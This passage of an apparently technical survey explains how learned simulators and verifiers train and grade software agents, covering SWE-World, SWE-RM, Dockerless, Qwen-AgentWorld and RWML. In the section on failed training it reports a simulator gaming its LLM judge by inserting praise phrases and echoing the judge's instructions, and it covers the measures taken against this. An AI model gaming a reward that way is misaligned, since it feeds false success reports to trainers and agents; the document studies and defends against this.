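If an agent succeeds on 10% of 1,000 attempts, the model predicts that 77 of the 100 correct patches and 239 of the 900 wrong ones will pass. Only 77 of its 316 predicted passes, or about 24%, are correct patches. If the agent succeeds on 30% of the attempts, the model predicts passes for 231 of the 300 correct patches and 186 of the 700 wrong ones, so about 55% of its predicted passes are correct patches.

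This range is realistic. Sun and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter agent, which resolved 25.6% of SWE-bench Verified before reinforcement learning. According to the formula, half of the attempts that earned this agent a reward on issues of that difficulty would have been failures.

The error rates may well change with the agent. A weak agent makes cruder mistakes, such as a patch that doesn't parse, and these should be easier to catch than a strong agent's near misses, so the 24% could be too pessimistic. But for any fixed error rates, predicted verdicts are least reliable for the agents with the most to learn. Developers who use the model to filter training data can reduce this problem by having a strong agent generate the attempts, as Sun and colleagues did.

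### Choosing among eight attempts

These errors matter less when the model is used to rank patches. Suppose that two of eight patches are correct and the model makes its errors independently at the rates above. A patch chosen at random is correct 25% of the time, while one chosen at random from those the model passes is correct about 53% of the time. Real errors are less independent, since an agent often makes the same mistake in several attempts and the model may miss it each time.

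SWE-World's reward model outputs only 0 or 1, which leaves many ties. Sun and colleagues therefore ask it for several verdicts on each patch and average them:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \hat{r}_i$$

With $M = 3$, a patch can score 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the agent submits the patch with the highest score. It is unclear how much the repetition adds, because Sun and colleagues list a temperature of 0 for this test, which should make the three verdicts agree nearly always.

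Sun and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter agent resolved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 68.2% when SWE-World's verifier ranked eight attempts. When two earlier YES/NO verifiers ranked the same agent's attempts, it resolved 59.4% with R2E-Gym's and 59.6% with one from OpenHands, a widely used framework for software agents. Scores with R2E-Gym's verifier stopped improving at about five attempts, while scores with SWE-World's were still improving at eight. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the simulated test run, which ties the verdict to the details of execution.

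The comparison is unequal, however. The appendix to their paper shows that the reward model's input, including for the ranking, contains the reference patch, an analysis written with the help of that patch, and the hidden tests. The older verifiers get none of these. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) lists the OpenHands verifier's input as the trajectory alone, and R2E-Gym's as the trajectory and the agent's patch. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of simulating tests from the benefit of having the answer.

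The rise to 68.2% shows how well the model recognises a correct patch when it has the reference patch to compare it with. This is relevant to training, where developers work with issues that people have already fixed. A new issue has no reference patch or hidden tests, so the result doesn't predict how much ranking would help there. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports similar gains from ranking eight attempts with SWE-World, from 57.8% to 70.2% for one agent and from 61.4% to 70.8% for another. The same limitation applies to these gains if the reward model received its usual input.

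### Grading without the answer

SWE-RM is a better guide to how much ranking can help on new issues, because its input is only the agent's trajectory and final patch. It keeps the YES/NO design and improves it mainly through scale. Shum and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 trajectories, compared with 2,636 for the SWE-Gym verifier. It also accepts inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, while most earlier verifiers were limited to 32,000. With the lower limit, only 12.5% of the attempts in one test fitted into the input, and the verifier had to ignore the rest, including any that were correct. Raising the limit to 256,000 tokens increased the resolve rate after ranking from 67.4% to 74.4%.

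Using SWE-RM to rank 32 attempts per issue raised the resolve rate from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. These gains of 10.4 and 7.6 points are smaller than SWE-World's 13.2-point gain and required four times as many attempts, but a developer could get them without knowing the solution.

A verifier's success at ranking attempts was a poor guide to how well it worked as a reward in training. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that raised the resolve rate by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Reinforcement learning improved steadily with the first but eventually collapsed with the second. The verifiers differed on two other measures, AUC and calibration. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct attempt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation,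 and the two verifiers differed by 0.095. A verifier is well calibrated if its scores match actual success rates, so that attempts scored 0.7 succeed about 70% of the time. The first verifier's calibration error was about a third of the second's.

Ranking uses only the top score for each issue, while reinforcement learning uses all of them. A verifier that reliably puts one good patch first can still score the other correct patches below the wrong ones, and an agent trained on those scores learns to avoid correct patches.

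AUC alone doesn't show how well a verifier will choose between patches either. On attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, SWE-Gym's verifier had an AUC of 0.776, close to SWE-RM's 0.783. But ranking with SWE-Gym's verifier gave 51.2%, slightly worse than making a single attempt, while ranking with SWE-RM gave 62.0%. The SWE-Gym verifier's shorter input limit probably explains part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the AUC pools attempts at all 500 issues, so a verifier can score well by recognising which issues are easy. This doesn't help it choose between eight patches for the same issue.

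For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score $s$ to the result of the real tests:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests pass} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent did not finish} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1, an attempt that passes never gets a lower reward than one that fails. The score also separates attempts with the same test result. Even when every attempt in a group fails, the agent can still learn, because the attempt that looks closest to a solution gets the highest reward.

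Training with both SWE-RM's score and real tests reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. Training with the score alone improved agents faster at first but gave a weaker final result. On four other benchmarks, the score alone and tests alone performed about equally, and the combination did best on all four. On SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, which covers languages other than Python, the score alone reached 33.0% and tests alone 33.3%. SWE-RM therefore worked best as a supplement to real tests, and its agents ran their code in real containers throughout.

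Adding a predicted score can turn noise into a strong training signal, because the group formula divides by the standard deviation and so only relative differences within a group count. Shum and colleagues sample 16 attempts per issue. Suppose all 16 fail, and the verifier gives one a score of 0.02 and the others 0.01. Both scores mean that the attempt is almost certainly wrong, but after normalisation the first gets +3.87 and the rest get −0.26, exactly as if the scores had been 0.9 and 0.1.

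### Searching the repository for evidence

Suppose a patch changes a function correctly, but the failing program calls a different one. The patch text alone doesn't reveal this, while a search of the repository would. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, built a verifier that makes such searches without running any of the project's code. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two to four questions. They ask where a fix has to take effect, how the code should behave, which existing tests would confirm this, and what else could break.
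2. For each question, a separate copy of the model searches the repository with commands that only read files. It returns a short answer with the file names and line numbers that support it.
3. The model reads the issue, both patches and the answers, and outputs 0 or 1. The score comes from the probabilities of these two tokens, by the same formula as for YES and NO.

The first two steps gather facts about the repository and the intended fix without using the agent's patch, and the third checks the patch against those facts. A single model with 9 billion parameters performs all three steps. Zeng and colleagues trained it on examples from a larger model, GLM-5, keeping only those in which GLM-5's verdict agreed with real test results.

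For example, the developers of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, fixed a bug in a label's colour by adding a helper variable. The agent instead added a condition to an existing line, and its patch passed the tests. The YES/NO verifier from DeepSWE, an open software agent, gave this patch a score of 0.035. Dockerless identified that the fix had to cover both the horizontal and the vertical axis, judged that the patch did so, and gave it 0.996.

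Zeng and colleagues tested their verifier, Dockerless, on 500 attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues, half of them correct. It had an AUC of 81.0 out of 100, compared with 66.7 for DeepSWE's verifier, the best of four trained open verifiers. On 276 attempts from a benchmark with several programming languages, their AUCs were 72.1 and 62.9.

Searching the repository accounts for only 2.7 points of the 14.3-point gain, since the AUC was still 78.3 when Zeng and colleagues removed the questions. Even the 2.7 is uncertain, because the AUC fell back to 79.6 with six questions and rose to 80.3 with eight. Much of the rest probably comes from the reference patch, which Dockerless receives at every step and the four older verifiers were not built to use. GPT-5.4 is a fairer comparison, since Zeng and colleagues gave it the reference patch too. It scored 75.9 without any special training, which is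 5.1 points below Dockerless. The comparison did not include SWE-RM, and its published AUC can't be set against these results because it comes from a different set of attempts. DeepSWE's verifier, for example, scored between 73 and 76 in Shum and colleagues' tests but 66.7 in this one.

### Training on Dockerless's verdicts

Zeng and colleagues then used the verifier to train an agent, starting from Qwen3.5-9B. The agent worked in a plain Linux installation, where it could run any command and get real output, but the libraries each project needs were missing. They collected 16,000 attempts, fine-tuned the agent on the 4,000 with the highest scores, and continued with reinforcement learning, using the average of two Dockerless scores as the reward. The final tests ran in full containers.

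| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| Fine-tuning on all 16,000 attempts | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 4,000 at random | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 4,000 from full containers | 60.0% | 48.3% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 4,000 chosen by Dockerless | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with DeepSWE's verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
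| The same, then reinforcement learning with Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

The filter helps. Training on all the attempts did not improve the agent, while training on the selected quarter brought it level with one that had learned from attempts in full containers. Reinforcement learning with Dockerless's rewards added less, with gains of 1.4 and 2.3 points on the first two benchmarks and none on SWE-Bench Pro, where real tests added only 0.4. Many of these differences are small. On SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless and real tests are two issues apart out of 500, and the whole gain over the untrained model is 12 issues. The improvement on SWE-bench Multilingual, from 41.3% to 50.0%, is much harder to attribute to chance.

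Dockerless removes the need to build a container for each repository, but it is slower than the tests it replaces. In the reinforcement-learning runs, an attempt took the agent 2,308 seconds on average, and Dockerless took about 180 more to grade it, the longest of the three reward sources. Grading was still only 7.2% of the total time. The method requires issues with a known fix, and its verifier was trained on real test results from 3,700 issues.

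Practising without containers also better prepared the agent to work without them. When Zeng and colleagues repeated the evaluation in the plain Linux installation, the agent trained with Dockerless lost 6.8 points on average, while the agent fine-tuned on attempts from full containers lost 9.4.

The results for two programming languages point the other way. After fine-tuning alone, the agent that had learned in full containers was ahead by 7.0 points on Rust and 13.3 on C, while the two agents were within 2.5 points of each other on Python, Go, JavaScript, Java and PHP. Rust and C programs have to be compiled, and the compiler reports type errors and missing pieces before anything runs. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the agent in the plain installation missed these messages while it worked, though they caution that two languages don't prove it. If they are right, a more accurate final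 verdict wouldn't close the gap, because the missing information belongs in the observations the agent receives while it works.

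## What data do these models need, and how are they trained?

Transition models and reward models both learn from records of real execution. A training example for a transition model pairs one context with the observation that the real environment returned next. An example for a reward model pairs one finished attempt with its real test result. In a slightly simplified version of the notation that Sun and colleagues use for SWE-World, the two datasets are

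$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{trans}} = \{(\kappa_t, o_{t+1})\}, \qquad \mathcal{D}_{\text{reward}} = \{(\kappa_H, r)\}$$

where $\kappa_t$ is the text that the model receives at step $t$, such as the issue, the command and the agent's patch so far, and $\kappa_H$ is the corresponding text for the finished attempt.

### What one attempt yields

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps trying to fix the `kernS` bug in a real container, reading or editing files in 28 steps and running code in 12. SWE-World leaves file operations to a sandbox, so only the 12 steps that run code become transition examples. The hidden tests run once at the end, which yields one verdict example. If the tests pass, developers can also use the whole trajectory to fine-tune an agent. The Qwen Team's model predicts every kind of observation, so the same attempt could supply it with 40 transition examples.

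Sun and colleagues collected such records by having two strong general models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, attempt issues from three public collections that come with working containers. Each attempt could last up to 100 turns. The final datasets contain about 26,000 transition examples and 21,000 verdict examples, each with and without a reasoning trace. An attempt has only one verdict but usually runs code several times, so the transition examples must be a small selection of the containers' output.

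Training is short. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, using 512 examples per update. The smaller model takes about 203 updates for four passes over the transition examples and about 82 for two passes over the verdict examples.

### Which records to keep

Developers who fine-tune an agent discard its failed attempts, because the agent would copy the mistakes. A transition model can learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones, because it is trained to predict what the terminal printed, and that output is correct even when the command was a bad idea. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) keeps failures in its data on websites and simulated science experiments because they show which poor actions lead to which bad observations. Training a simulator only on successes would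 give it fewer examples of crashes and error messages, so it would probably predict too often that a script works.

If a container is missing a library, even a perfect patch can produce an import error. The recorded error is real, but nothing in the model's input explains it, so the model can only learn to predict import errors at random. The damage is worse for verdicts, because a correct patch would be labeled "fail". Sun and colleagues therefore removed attempts with damaged container images, failed installations or abnormal logs.

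The Qwen Team applies similar filters in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. It drops attempts on phones, browsers and desktops that a CAPTCHA or server error interrupted. It also drops turns in which the screen didn't change after an action, usually because of a slow connection, since a model trained on these could learn to copy the previous screen whatever the agent does. When an agent gets stuck in a cycle of malformed commands and error messages, the team skips the bad turns but carries the current state forward, so that the next valid turn still has a correct history.

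Because of these filters, the simulated environment has fewer problems such as server timeouts and CAPTCHAs than the real one. Instructions in the prompt can reintroduce some of them. The Qwen Team adds instructions about the output to part of its training data, mainly for terminals, so that the model learns to follow them.

Developers can also prepare a model for missing information. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) deliberately truncates some training histories, sometimes leaving only the opening prompts, and marks how many characters are missing. This trains the model to predict from an incomplete record, as it must when a transcript is too long for its input. The dataset also includes extra descriptions of the environment's true state, written by a language model to make the simulator easier to steer.

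### Balancing passes and failures

If 70% of the collected attempts failed, a reward model could be right 70% of the time by always predicting failure. Sun and colleagues prevent this by discarding examples of the more common outcome until there are equal numbers of passes and failures.

This ratio also affects what a score means. Suppose a share $q$ of the training attempts passed, but the share is $p$ among the attempts that the model later grades. If passing and failing attempts otherwise look the same in both sets, a score $s$ corresponds to a real probability $P$ given by

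$$\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

Shum and colleagues tested several ratios while developing SWE-RM, their YES/NO verifier, with the total amount of data fixed. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the verifier's scores and the actual success rates. The resolve rates were measured after the verifier ranked 32 attempts per issue.

| Passes to failures in training | Calibration error, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Calibration error, Qwen3-Coder-Max | Resolve rate, Flash | Resolve rate, Max |
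|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

The ratio hardly affects ranking, because lowering every score keeps them in the same order, but it has a large effect on calibration. At 1:8, only a ninth of the training attempts passed, while Qwen3-Coder-Max succeeds on 67% of issues. By the formula, a score of 0.2 from a verifier trained at this ratio should mean a success rate of about 80%.

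Shum and colleagues chose a 2:1 ratio, which gave the best calibration for both agents. But both agents resolve more than half of the issues, so the result may not hold for weaker ones. If a verifier outputs a score, that score can be corrected afterwards. SWE-World's reward model outputs only 0 or 1, so the effect of training on balanced data remains in its outputs.

### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

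A record of real execution contains the output but no reasoning that leads to it. Sun and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, supply the reasoning afterwards:

1. The model receives the full context together with the true result.
2. It writes a derivation that runs forward from the code to the result, as if the result were unknown. The prompt asks it to follow the execution line by line or block by block, compare the two patches, and phrase outcomes as expectations. It must not quote the true test report.
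3. It copies the true result, unchanged, after the reasoning.
4. A language model acting as judge checks the reasoning and discards traces that are invalid or reveal the answer.

The simulator then learns to write the reasoning $z$ followed by the true result $y$, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P_\theta(z \mid \kappa) - \log P_\theta(y \mid \kappa, z)$$

Chen and colleagues train DreamGym's model with the same two-part loss. Its reasoning traces also come from a language model that is given the next page and generates an explanation of why the action led there.

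The filter matters because the simulator won't be given the answer when it is used. Suppose a trace begins by stating that the `kernS` test fails and then explains why. The second term of the loss is then easy to minimize during training, since $z$ already contains the answer. But a simulator that follows this pattern in use would have to predict the outcome before reasoning about it and then justify that prediction.

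A subtler kind of leak is harder to filter out. A model told in advance that a test fails can go straight to the one faulty line out of fifty. Its trace is valid and doesn't quote the test result, but it doesn't show how to find that line without being given the result.

### Why reasoning helps verdicts more

In Sun and colleagues' comparison, reasoning made little difference to the transition model. An agent resolved 55.2% of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified when its feedback came from the version without reasoning, and 56.0% when it came from the version with reasoning, a gain of four issues. Reasoning helped the reward model much more. With 4,000 training examples, it raised accuracy from 0.578 to 0.712.

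If about 55% of the test attempts were correct, as in the earlier comparison of reward models, always predicting "pass" would have scored almost as high as the lower figure. Recall was 0.704 for both versions, so all of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong patches. Under the same assumption, the share of wrong patches that the model passed fell from about 58% to 28%. More data helped less than reasoning did. The final 32-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 21,000 examples with reasoning, reached 0.754.

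Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the consequences of an error. If a simulated error message has a slightly wrong line number, the agent can usually still interpret it, continue, and correct itself later. A verdict has only two values, so a single misread test can reverse it.

The difference between the two measurements also favours this conclusion. Sun and colleagues compared verdicts directly with real test results, but judged the transition model by whether an agent eventually fixed the issue. Reasoning could have made the simulated output considerably more accurate without changing many final patches. The experiment shows that reasoning does little for the agent's resolve rate, but not how much it improves the predictions themselves.

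Reasoning also slows down every command the transition model simulates, whereas the reward model judges each attempt only once. Sun and colleagues therefore run reinforcement learning with a reward model that reasons and a transition model that does not.

### Building simulation into the language model

SWE-World's fine-tuning adapts an existing language model to one kind of environment. The Qwen Team starts earlier and puts simulation into the pre-training of *Qwen-AgentWorld*. It collected more than 10 million trajectories from three sources:

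- its own terminals, code sandboxes, phones, browsers and desktops, on which agents carry out automatically generated tasks
- public records, such as terminal recordings and logs of agents' function calls, which a group of specialised agents cleans and scores
- trajectories left over from the development of other Qwen models

The first two sources feed the pre-training stage, and the third feeds the two later stages. No data appears in more than one stage.

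Pre-training uses ordinary next-token prediction. The data includes trajectories and professional texts on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and industrial control. The texts are included because a simulated hospital system, for example, has to return plausible medical records, and trajectories alone contain too few of the relevant facts.

Many observations teach a model very little. Some services repeat the request they received, and an agent's note-taking tool may simply return the note. Deleting these turns would damage the history, so the Qwen Team keeps them in the input and leaves most of them out of the loss. If $m_t$ is 1 for a turn that counts and 0 for a masked one, the loss over a trajectory is

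$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log P_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid c, h_t, a_t)$$

To decide which turns to mask, software compares the set of words in the action, $W_a$, with the set in the observation, $W_o$. The two main measures are overlap and novelty:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|W_a \cap W_o|}{|W_a|}, \qquad \text{novelty} = \frac{|W_o \setminus W_a|}{|W_o|}$$

For example, suppose an action consists of the six words "create_note title groceries text milk eggs" and the service answers "ok title groceries text milk eggs". Five of the action's six words come back, so overlap is 83%. Only "ok" is new, so novelty is 17%. This counts as an echo. Together with the relative lengths of the two texts, the measures sort turns into these categories:

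| Kind of turn | Example | Share that counts in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Reading a file returns its contents | 100% |
| Expansion | Fetching a page returns the page and extra data | 100% |
| Action | Sending an email returns "sent" | 100% |
| Transformation | A long input returns a status word | 50% |
| Boilerplate | A service repeats much of the request | 10% |
| Echo | A note-taking tool returns the note | 5% |

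Turns that fit none of these categories count in full. The method needs no knowledge of particular tools, which is useful with seven kinds of environment and many thousands of functions. However, it measures novelty only against the latest action, so if an agent displays the same file three times, all three turns count as new information.

*Model What Matters* (2026) proposes a different criterion for an agent that learns to act and predict at the same time. It uses the agent's later responses to select which parts of an observation to predict, and adjusts their weight according to how confident the model already is. This accounts for task relevance but ties the selection to one agent's behaviour. A general simulator can't rely on that because it has to serve agents that pay attention to other things.

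### A small set of reasoning examples

After pre-training, the model can continue a transcript but doesn't reason before it answers. The second stage teaches it to reason first, using only 7,094 examples. A general reasoning model made three predictions for each of 10,250 candidate turns. An independent judge scored and compared the predictions, and the Qwen Team kept the best one if its score was high enough. The team kept a prediction for 69.2% of the turns overall, 86.5% of those from terminals and 61.9% of those from software repositories.

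This method avoids the main weakness of reasoning written backwards from the answer, because it selects traces after the model has made its prediction. However, it yields no trace for the 31% of candidates where none of the three attempts was good enough. These are probably the hardest cases, where a trace would have been most useful. Working backwards from the answer can produce a trace for them too, though it may be misleading.

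The examples also vary the instructions. An automated process wrote 12 versions of the system prompt for the three stages, from about 30 lines to about 1,100, and human reviewers approved each one. The reasoning examples use 10 of them at random so the model doesn't depend on one wording.

### Rewarding a good prediction

In the third stage, the simulator itself is trained with reinforcement learning. It generates several predictions of the same observation, and training makes the better ones more likely. Judging these predictions is harder than judging an agent's patch, which either passes its tests or fails them, because two predictions can differ in a timestamp, a file name or a whole error message.

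For this stage the Qwen Team used 92,308 examples, of which 34,125 came from terminals and 8,181 from software repositories. A language model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The average times five gives a score between 5 and 25. Some examples also come with a small program that checks the prediction exactly and awards 0 or 25. The Qwen Team combines the two scores at a ratio of 9:1. If the ratio works as a weighting within each example, the reward is

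$$r = 0.9 \cdot 5\bar{d} + 0.1 \cdot 25v$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the average rubric score and $v$ is 1 if the program accepts the prediction and 0 otherwise. A prediction with an average of 4 then earns 20.5 if it passes the check and 18 if it fails. The whole effect of the check is 2.5 points, which is what a change of about 0.56 in the average rubric score would be worth. It gives a fixed reference that no choice of words can influence, but most of the reward still depends on the judge.

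All five scores improved during training. Factuality gained the most, at 11.3%, but practice in reasoning can't supply facts that the model never learned, and factuality remained the lowest score throughout.

### How the training went wrong

*Qwen-AgentWorld* also describes several failed attempts. At first, the Qwen Team split each trajectory into one training example per turn. Neighbouring examples then had nearly identical inputs, since the input for turn 20 contains everything in the input for turn 19. Training quickly collapsed. The Qwen Team relates this to a known failure in agent training, in which the rewards stop varying, so the model has nothing to learn from, and its output degenerates.

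The remedy was to take one random turn from each trajectory. Trajectories average 13.4 turns, so this leaves more than 90% of the turns unused. This kind of training therefore gets only one example from a trajectory that may yield dozens for fine-tuning.

Two other reward designs worked badly. In the first, a judge saw the real observation and chose whether the current prediction or one from the model before this stage was closer to it. Training converged slowly because the judge's choices became erratic when both predictions were plausible but worded differently. In the second, a judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, and training barely converged. As predictions approached the real text, the judge had no sound basis for telling the two apart. It rejected many good predictions and could reject even a perfect one as easily as accept it.

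The model also learned to raise the judge's score without making its predictions more accurate. It inserted phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into the predicted observations and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. An agent trained on this output would read that its operations had succeeded when nothing supported this.

The Qwen Team took three measures against this. First, praise doesn't affect the exact checks. Second, the judge's instructions separate content with only one correct value from content that can vary, and the judge grades the first kind by exact match. Third, software removes the reasoning trace and passes only the predicted observation to the judge, so the model can't use the trace to influence its grade.

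### Measuring closeness in meaning

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a method, RWML, that needs no judge. It trains an agent to predict the consequences of its own actions before the agent learns to complete tasks. A separate, fixed model $E$ turns the predicted and the real observation into lists of numbers, and the reward depends on the distance between them, based on the same cosine similarity that DreamGym uses to find similar past steps:

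$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{o}_{t+1}), E(o_{t+1})\big) < \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Ordinary fine-tuning penalises a prediction for each word that differs from the record, even if the meaning is the same. RWML gives full reward to any wording close enough to the record, as determined by a threshold $\tau$.

The training data comes from the agent's own attempts. Before training, RWML removes most of the easy examples. To find them, it fine-tunes a second model on 10% of the data and uses that model to predict, ten times each, the observations in the rest. If the predictions for an example nearly always earn the reward, RWML keeps that example with a probability of 10%.

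This thinning step was essential on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, where 43.2% of the untrained 7-billion-parameter agent's actions were invalid. Repetitive responses to invalid actions would otherwise dominate the training. The agent succeeded on 13.0% of tasks before training, 32.6% with the full method, and only 2.9% when thinning was left out. When scripts replaced the agent's own actions, so that none were invalid, leaving out the thinning no longer caused a large drop.

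The comparison with a judge supports the Qwen Team's experience. When a language model awarded graded scores in place of the distance measure, the agent succeeded on only 3.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 14.5% when the judge could award only 0 or 1. The judge sometimes rewarded manipulated answers. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench, a stronger base model narrowed the differences. The results were 38.8% with the distance measure, and 33.7% and 31.3% with the two judges.

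RWML also damaged the model's other abilities less than fine-tuning on the same data did. After training on ALFWorld, scores on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell by 2.4 points with RWML and by 10.1 with fine-tuning. This difference matters most when the same model has to both predict and act, because a separate simulator needs to retain only the knowledge it uses for its predictions.

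A distance in meaning can be small even when the difference is decisive. "44 passed" and "43 passed, 1 failed" are about the same thing and may get nearly the same numbers, but only the first shows that the agent's patch works. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey by Li, Wang and colleagues, describes the same problem in online shopping, where a predicted page can closely resemble the real one but omit the product the agent is looking for.

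The survey reports a remedy called BehR, which measures the effect on a fixed agent $\pi$. If the agent's next recorded action was $a$, the reward is

$$r = -\big|\log \pi(a \mid \hat{o}) - \log \pi(a \mid o)\big|$$

The reward is highest, at zero, when the agent is equally likely to take that action after the predicted observation and after the real one. The missing product would lower the reward a lot, while rewording the shop's footer would barely affect it. But BehR depends on the fixed agent. If that agent ignores a warning, the simulator can leave the warning out without lowering its reward.

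### How many records are enough?

When observations are simple, a few thousand records can be enough to train a useful simulator. Chen and colleagues trained DreamGym's model on between 2,000 and 20,000 transitions. On WebShop, the simulated online shop, 10,000 transitions were enough for an 8-billion-parameter simulator to produce agents that succeeded on more than half of the tasks. With 20,000 transitions, a 3-billion-parameter simulator produced agents that succeeded on about 55%. An attempt has roughly ten steps, so 20,000 transitions correspond to only about 2,000 attempts.

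Prior knowledge can replace some of this data. On WebArena, a model already trained on web pages did better than the 8-billion-parameter model when there were few records, but the difference disappeared as the number of records grew.

Models need more training data when the test is much stricter. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transition models for five text environments and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real observation and reward exactly. They varied the training data from 1,000 to 160,000 trajectories. In three environments with fixed rules (ALFWorld, a set of science experiments and a text adventure), accuracy levelled off at around 20,000 trajectories. On WebShop it kept rising until about 70,000. On StableToolBench, which covers calls to a wide range of online services, it was still rising at 160,000.

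These figures count whole trajectories, except for StableToolBench, where each example is a single call. The trajectory counts therefore represent many times more data than DreamGym's, even where the numbers look alike. The two WebShop results are compatible because a few thousand attempts can teach a simulator to write pages that are good enough to practise on, while reproducing the shop's actual search results takes far more.

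Model size follows the same pattern. In the three environments with fixed rules, models with 1.5 billion parameters learned most of what there was to learn, and larger models helped mainly with WebShop and StableToolBench. Training one model on several environments also helped when each supplied only 1,000 trajectories, especially for WebShop and the text adventure, but a model trained on StableToolBench alone did better there.

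No comparable curve exists for the output of software projects, which resemble StableToolBench more than a text adventure because every repository has its own functions and error messages. For verdicts on software, Shum and colleagues found that verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts could make ranking worse as the number of candidates grew, because a single wrong patch with a high score can be chosen over a correct one. Ranking improved up to about 25,000 training attempts and little after that, while calibration kept improving up to 100,000. With 500 attempts, the calibration error was 0.481, seven times as high as with 100,000. SWE-World's 21,000 verdict examples are close to the point where ranking levelled off, though its reward model works differently.

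Teaching a model to reason takes much less data than teaching it how the environment behaves. The Qwen Team used more than 10 million trajectories but only 7,094 reasoning examples, about 0.07% as many. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, WebWorld, a simulator of web pages, trained on 1.06 million real trajectories and then learned to reason from only 0.09% as much data.

### Whose attempts, and on which projects?

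A simulator must also predict the results of actions that are rare in its training data. Li, Wang and colleagues trained simulators on data collected with GPT-4o and found that they worked less well for weaker agents, which take actions that GPT-4o would not. They then compared two simulators of the science environment, one trained on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o and the other on 1,000 each from GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B.

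Their measure was a consistency ratio. An agent worked in the simulator, and the researchers replayed its actions in the real environment. They then divided the success rate of the replayed actions by the agent's normal success rate there, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates are equal. For GPT-4o-mini, a weak agent absent from both training sets, the ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81.

That is the most favourable case. The percentages match 12 and 20 successes in 195 tasks, so the increase amounts to eight tasks. Three other agents were absent from both training sets. GPT-4 Turbo's ratio rose from 1.06 to 1.16, GPT-4.1's stayed at 0.84, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.92 to 0.82. The average over all four absent agents rose from 0.83 to 0.91. For the four agents that supplied the mixed data, the average fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.79, mainly because Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio dropped from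 0.87 to 0.75. More varied training data seems to help most when an agent behaves unlike GPT-4o, but it doesn't help every agent, not even every agent that supplied some of it.

Shum and colleagues found a similar benefit for verifiers that judge patches. A verifier trained on attempts by both Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 separated good patches from bad ones better than a verifier trained on either model's attempts alone. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts, its AUC was 0.804, compared with 0.785 and 0.778 for the two verifiers trained on a single model's attempts.

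SWE-World has two gaps of this kind. First, its simulator learned only from attempts by GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, but Sun and colleagues also used it to train a 4-billion-parameter agent, whose mistakes are likely to be cruder and more varied. Second, the training records come from issues with working containers, in collections that cover 10, 11 and 1,429 repositories, but the simulator is partly meant for repositories that never built. Sun and colleagues gathered 16,550 issues from 3,763 repositories without requiring a container. If a project fails to build because it depends on unusual or outdated libraries, its real output may differ from anything in the training data, and nobody can check the prediction without a working container.

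## How is the accuracy of a learned simulator measured?

Every test of a simulator needs real observations to compare with. Researchers make the comparison after a single prediction, after a whole simulated attempt, or only after the agent has finished its work, and these tests can give different results for the same simulator. Predicted verdicts are simpler to check because each either matches the real test result or doesn't.

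### Comparing single predictions

In the most common test, the model receives the real history up to some step and the agent's real action, and predicts the next observation. A program can check whether the prediction matches the real observation exactly. This works where the environment always uses the same wording, but it rejects a correct terminal output with a different timestamp. Word-overlap scores drop only slightly when the timestamp differs, but they also drop only slightly when a file name is wrong.

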